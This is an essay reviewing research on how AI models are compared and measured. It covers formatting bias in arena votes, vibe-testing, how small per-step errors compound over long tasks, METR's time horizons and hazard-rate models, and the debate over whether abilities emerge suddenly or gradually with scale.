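Presentation can influence a vote when accuracy doesn't decide it. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for other formatting and for which models wrote the two answers. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%, equivalent to about 18 rating points, which is more than three times the general gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Length can matter too. In the human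 votes that *RSI Arena* (2026) reports, the longer answer won 72% of 999 comparisons.

Not all of this is necessarily bias, since a clear layout can be part of a good answer and longer answers may be more complete. If formatting merely misled voters, removing its influence should bring the ratings closer to benchmark results, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of that. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the Compar:IA ratings and Epoch AI's capabilities index was 0.72 before they adjusted for formatting and 0.70 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

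A correlation of 0.72 means ordinary votes track capability fairly well across a wide range of models, but they are much less dependable for comparing models near the top. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Companies can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025), and then changed its rules.

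In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers with professional or academic backgrounds each put the same 62 questions to ten AI systems. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched a reference answer from experts, without knowing which system had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3. The other eight systems, which included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, averaged between 1.8 and 1.9, too close for the ratings to distinguish them.

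This is weaker evidence than it looks that people can't tell many leading models apart, even with an answer key. The averages are so near the bottom of the scale that a floor effect may be hiding differences between the systems. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low mark just for differing from the single reference answer. Two of the eight systems, ChatGPT and Copilot, also ran the same underlying model, so we would expect them to tie.

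### Are the differences absent from easy tasks, or only unscored?

Two models that both answer an easy question correctly get the same benchmark mark, even if one solved it directly and the other tried two wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to use such differences to predict how models will do on harder questions. The team came from LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the UK's AI Security Institute and several European institutes.

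To simulate new releases, the researchers grouped existing models by the half-year in which they appeared, then treated one group as known and the next as new. They drew questions from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and counted a question as easy if the three best models in the known group had all answered it correctly. They used the remaining, harder questions and item response theory to measure each new model's actual ability.

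The predictor had to base the predictions only on easy questions that the new model had answered correctly. For each question, the predictor could read the transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, messages and use of tools. By design, every transcript ended in a correct answer, so counting correct answers could not help with the predictions.

As a baseline, the researchers ignored the transcripts and guessed that each new model was as able as the average known one. Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, that guess had a mean squared error of 1.37. In the best method, a language model compared transcripts two at a time and judged which showed more ability. Its error was 0.26, 5.3 times smaller. Taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or measuring simple features such as length, did not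 reliably beat the baseline across the four fields combined.

On at least some easy tasks, models differ in ways that ordinary scoring discards. People chatting with a model may not see these differences, because they mostly read its messages. Hiding the models' messages made no significant difference to the predictions in any field. Hiding their reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, and hiding their use of tools raised it about fourfold in cybersecurity.

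The easy questions were also very different from small talk, since they came from benchmarks that include graduate-level science and repairs to real software. They were easy only for the best models of the time. The experiment gives no reason to think that anyone could rank models from casual conversation, such as a request for film recommendations.

The method can also fail badly. In early 2025, developers released the first of what the researchers call reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges that compared five of these models with models from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error for the five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same months. The unfamiliar reasoning text caused only part of this error, which was still 3.37 when the text was hidden. In mathematics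 and science, the method did no better than the simple guess in four of the ten periods the researchers tested.

Comparing transcripts seems to work when new models behave much like old ones. But it failed when a new kind of model came out, which is when testers would most want a warning.

### What users notice that benchmarks leave out

People who trust their own impressions over benchmark scores also have some reason to. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own prompts and judging the results informally. They found that 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often thought benchmarks missed how well a model suited their style and way of working, though 92% said they looked for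 correctness too. The respondents were volunteers from social media, and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the percentages may not hold for the public.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the way a user asks could change which model is judged better. They rewrote 100 short Python problems to suit four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had AI judges compare pairs of models' answers from each user's point of view. An answer that worked beat one that didn't, and when both worked or both failed, the judges chose between them based on qualities such as clarity and tone.

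Judged from a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o 9% of the time with the original wording and 94% of the time with the beginner's wording. A neutral paraphrase left the figure at 8%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the reversal. GPT-5.1 often gave concise answers to the bare problems, and it probably explained more once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking. A benchmark with standard wording would have hidden this difference. The result needs checking with real beginners, because Itzhak and colleagues' small comparison of human and AI judgements was inconclusive for the rewritten prompts.

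People's tastes also differ enough to outweigh a modest difference in benchmark scores. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that collects answers from ten models and shows each user the one that best fits the prompt and their tastes. They estimate that users would prefer its choice to the answer from the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time, or 54% if the service used only the prompt. The models that the personalised service chose averaged 63 on a combined benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini. The preference estimates come from past votes, not tests with live users. If they are right, matching a model to a person can matter as much as Opus 4.5's lead over Grok 4.1 on expert prompts.

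The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed how quickly users notice a change in tone. *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* (Crouse, 2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed its predecessors on several benchmarks. Yet when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the same time, it set off what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history. The complaints Fortune (2025) describes were about personality rather than faults. Users found the new model colder, and more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

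Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that same month that "the models have already saturated the chat use case". This is plausible if he meant correctness, since the leading models could probably already answer everyday questions nearly as well as possible. It is much less plausible if he meant everything people want from a chatbot, because users had just noticed a difference between models and objected to it within days.

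Some of GPT-5's other users reacted differently. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT‑5 rollout was botched* quotes Altman as saying that traffic through OpenAI's interface for developers doubled in 48 hours. Developers use it to build software and automate work, where improvements should be easier to see than in conversation. But traffic could also have doubled because developers were eager to try a new model, whether or not it was better.

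## Why long and many-step tasks separate models

Developers who build software with a language model usually need it to complete many steps in a row, while many chat messages need only one good reply. A difference between two models that is too small to notice in one reply can become very large over many steps.

### What makes a task complex

The most obvious source of complexity is the number of steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

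Debugging requires keeping a lot in mind, which can be hard even when each step is simple. Other tasks are complex because they require search. At each point there are many possible moves, most of them don't lead to a solution, and the solver may have to go back and try again.

Tasks are also harder when they give little feedback. A programmer whose tests fail learns about a mistake within seconds, but someone who designs a bad study may not find out for months. METR's staff read the records of about 60 failed attempts by AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the agents seemed to struggle most when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information.

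### How small error rates add up

The effect of the number of steps is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is p^n. The table compares a model that gets 99.9% of steps right with one that gets 99% right.

| Steps | 99.9% per step | 99% per step | Gap (percentage points) |
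|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 77.5% | 7.7% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

To tell the two models apart by the earlier test for luck, a tester would need about 520 single steps from each, but only about five 100-step tasks. The total number of steps is similar, but a user who sees only finished tasks would notice the difference after about five.

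The gap in success rates peaks at about 255 steps and then shrinks, because even the better model fails most tasks that are long enough. Tasks can therefore be too short or too long to separate the models, just as they can be too easy or too hard. However, the better model's lead in log-odds grows with length, from 2.3 on a single step to 2.8 at 100 steps and 9.5 at 1,000, whereas in the one-parameter item response formula it stays constant as difficulty changes.

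Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If one wrong step ruins a task and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, which makes it useful for jobs ten times as long. On a benchmark of short questions, this improvement would look tiny, and a reader might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

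### Testing the assumptions

Real models break both of the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

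In a test of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors was below 50% by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves and varied how many of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier total was right, so the length of the conversation caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong totals. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

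Some models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but they were still prone to self-conditioning, which means making more errors when the history contains their earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when all the earlier totals were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models the whole list of words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. Someone who checked a few single additions would have seen no mistakes from any of the three.

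Adding numbers is a narrow skill, and a model can split a long sum into independent parts, which it can't do with most real projects. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Even a reasoning model can fail more often on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, chains of small calculations where each used the previous result. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed.

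In a later experiment, Zhao found that most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, rather than from having to produce more answers. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop. Having more material to keep track of can therefore lower p itself, and a p measured on short tasks will then overestimate success on long ones.

A model that can recover from its errors can finish longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Two models that make mistakes equally often can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can finish, and a user who sees only single replies is unlikely to discover which one corrects its mistakes.

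### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared standard language models with reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's V3 with its R1, on puzzles made harder by adding one disk, checker or block at a time. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper concludes that reasoning only delays this collapse, and that both kinds of model eventually reach the same fundamental limits.

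Compounding errors could produce a similar collapse without any such limit. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a chart of success against the number of disks, its performance would seem to collapse, partly because a nearly complete solution earns no credit.

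Sinha and colleagues interpret the failures as mistakes in carrying out a correct plan, because the models followed the right procedure for many moves before going wrong. The adding experiment supports this interpretation, since models failed there even though the researchers had given them the plan.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises three other objections. First, some answers may have been too long for the models to write. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, so at ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the answer alone would take about 330,000 tokens. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution, but the scoring still counted not solving them as a failure. Third, the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require a lot of search.

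Alex Lawsen, the comment's only human author, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the arguments themselves. The arguments weaken the claim of a fundamental limit much more than they weaken the finding about medium puzzles, because a cap on output can't explain why reasoning models did better on puzzles whose answers fit well within it. The comment recommends letting models express solutions in other ways. For example, a short program that prints the moves would solve a Tower of Hanoi of any size. Whether a model collapses can therefore depend on the test setup.

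*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model did far better than earlier ones on tasks that need several reasoning steps in a row, including all the puzzles in the set. The testers estimate that it solves half of the problems that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028.

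These were different puzzles, so the results don't show how large a Tower of Hanoi Astra could solve by writing out each move. But any model that makes occasional uncorrected errors will fail once the puzzle is large enough, so the size at which it fails is more informative than the failure itself.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into countable steps. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it, and calculates a model's time horizon from its results on tasks of different lengths.

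METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this less than it would an ordinary mean. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the tasks.

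Next, METR runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability.

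The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. In METR's original results from March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A curve with those two horizons has a β of about 1 and predicts a success rate of about 94% on four-minute tasks and 11% on eight-hour ones.

With the same β, a model with a four-hour horizon would beat one with a one-hour horizon by only about 2 percentage points on two-minute tasks. Its lead would grow to 33 points on two-hour tasks, then shrink to about 7 points on 40-hour tasks.

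METR found in 2025 that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon had grown at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* concludes that models which sometimes succeed at hard tasks still can't reliably do moderately long ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour office work. The professionals who set the times knew little about the projects beforehand, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Someone already familiar with a project might finish much sooner.

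### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents might face a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need. The chance of success would then be

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The p^n formula can also be applied to minutes instead of steps, if an agent has the same chance of getting through each minute of a task without failing. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number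 instead of two.

Some evidence already suggested that constant risk was too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. People's success also fell more slowly than constant risk predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so the predicted rate at 12 hours was about 6%, but the actual rate was above 20%.

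Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites a new analysis that used a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to describe how risk changes over time. Risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The analysis estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and the estimate for every model was significantly below 1.

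The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly changes the horizon at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve, and Ord says the data can't show which is right.

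The Weibull result also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Agents will fail most of the hard tasks early, so the long tasks they complete will mostly be easy ones. The overall risk will appear to fall with length even though it never changes within any task. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that constant, falling or even rising risk within tasks can produce the kind of curve METR usually finds.

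METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. A GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every task had been a coin flip, six runs of a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Zhao also cites another group that used repeated runs to correct for these differences and found values of k above 1, meaning that the risk of failure rises during a task. But that correction assumes that longer tasks aren't harder minute by minute, which the same data can't confirm.

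### When models outgrow the longest tasks

METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and it has been running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger collection still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. If a model passes almost every task, the position of its curve depends on a few failures among the longest ones, and METR often estimates the lengths of those tasks because it has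 no timings for them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Its authors warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks.

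The update also includes work that a computer can't easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on problems with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, but less easily on work where success is vague or takes months to show. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

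### When length is a poor guide

How long a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models, even within METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

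The horizon also looks much shorter in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines work the company's researchers hand to AI agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main results. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

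A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours for this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates an even larger difference at 80% reliability. Naam calculated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and found them 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

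Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which is probably part of the explanation, but the two kinds of horizon also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task it counts as two hours long might take an experienced researcher much less time. Some research tasks may also be impossible for anyone, and an agent's failure on those isn't evidence of how long a task it can handle.

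The type of work mattered more than its length in OpenAI's data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point drop in success between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour ones. In log-odds, the difference between the two types of work is as large as the effect of making a task roughly 40 times longer, if each further doubling of length had the same effect as that one.

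One likely reason is that tasks of the same length can differ in complexity. A person may spend three hours monitoring a training run mostly because the run is slow, and make few decisions in that time. Three hours of writing inference code can involve hundreds of choices that depend on one another, and a mistake in one may not show up until the whole program runs.

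## Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually

A small gain in reliability per step can turn a model that nearly always fails a long task into one that usually finishes it. A similar effect may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. If abilities really do appear suddenly at a certain size, two models with similar overall scores could differ completely on a particular task, and tests of smaller models would not predict the difference.

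### The curves that started the debate

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They gathered dozens of examples and plotted models' scores against the computation used to train them. The typical curve stays near the level of random guessing, then climbs steeply once models pass a certain size.

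One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the smallest to do clearly better had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Among Google's LaMDA models, scores began to rise at 68 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower it.

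A flat curve is also weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

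In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Their first premise is that models get better at predicting single tokens smoothly as they grow. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, and it tends to fall as a power of the model's size. The chance of getting a token right is then

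p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one.

The second premise concerns exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is fully right with probability p^L, as with tasks of many steps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

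| Relative size | Each digit right | All ten digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

Anyone who looked only at exact answers would think the ability to add appeared around the fourth row. The third premise is that small test sets make the change look more sudden. The second model gets about one sum in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 sums it would almost certainly score zero and look as if it couldn't add at all. The last premise is that another way of scoring removes the jump. In this example, the number of wrong digits falls steadily from row to row.

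Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring method, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the longer answers showed a jump. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the jump disappeared, and with a larger set of test questions even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that counts only the model's top option. They also produced a jump in simple image models by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

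### How well the argument holds up

The paper acknowledges that its independence assumption is false, but accuracy in its arithmetic tests did fall with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. A bigger weakness is that it tested too few models. The two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the data can't show how performance improved between those sizes. The paper claims only that some reported sudden jumps in ability are mirages.

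Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit couldn't explain every jump, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right.

Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum gains almost nothing when a model goes from eight wrong digits to three. In the table, the first three models are useless for this job and the last might be worth using if its answers are checked, so the rise in exact answers matters to that user even though accuracy on individual digits did not rise suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a task may depend on what people want from it. Their argument weakens the claim that such rises are unpredictable more than the claim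 that they are steep. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same training loss did about equally well regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and grade-school mathematics in both languages), scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

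The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They also tried the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the mirage paper. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. But a model that is still guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. On four-option questions, a model that picks at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Before reaching the threshold, Du and colleagues' models improved on this measure, but did no better than 0.75.

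Scores climb gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the study's training text and way of dividing it into tokens. Some of the flat stretch might come from models that hadn't yet learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. This can't explain all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

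### Jumps that depend on luck

Developers usually train one large model of each size, so they can't see how much of its success was luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models per size that differed only in the random choices made during training. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and a cluster that couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size might have seen several failures and then a sudden success.

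The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring method alone didn't create them. Models with only one layer also failed on the longer sums however wide the researchers made them, so those sums required a minimum depth.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden jumps in ability within single training runs. The researchers used copies of the Pythia models saved during training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This happened at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers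 transferred the learned attention patterns to the copy saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement.

The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the main tests used a single prompt per task. Still, the result suggests how both sides could be partly right. If a benchmark depends on hundreds of small skills, and a model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, the model's overall score will rise smoothly.

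### Forecasting a score before the model exists

OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's coding results before it had finished training the model. It tested models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation on HumanEval, its set of Python problems, and fitted the formula

−mean(log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the training computation, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of successful attempts at a problem. The ten-digit sum follows the same kind of law. The natural logarithm of the chance of a fully correct answer is −16, −8, −4, −2, −1 and −0.5 from the top of that table to the bottom. It halves each time, so someone who could measure the small models precisely enough could forecast how the large ones would perform.

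The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest of OpenAI's six difficulty groups and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also limited the formula to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. The method therefore couldn't forecast the kind of ability people worry about, one that all the smaller models seemed to lack.

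Predicting the mean logarithm of a model's pass rates isn't enough to predict its ordinary benchmark score, which is the average pass rate. Pass rates of 1% and 100% on two problems have the same mean logarithm as 10% on both, but they average 50.5% rather than 10%.

Extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline on Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or training method, so outsiders can't tell whether scale caused the reversal.

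Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with training computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers considered only the listed options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Accuracy tracked computation less closely still.

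Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability will answer correctly if it gives the other three 20% each, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 50%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, barely helped. The three researchers who wrote the mirage paper also worked on this study, which qualifies their earlier conclusion by showing that a continuous score can still be hard to predict.

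### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. Scores can rise sharply, and researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and its individual tries succeeded 23.5% of the time. The model already had the capability, but a test that allowed only one try per problem had hidden it.

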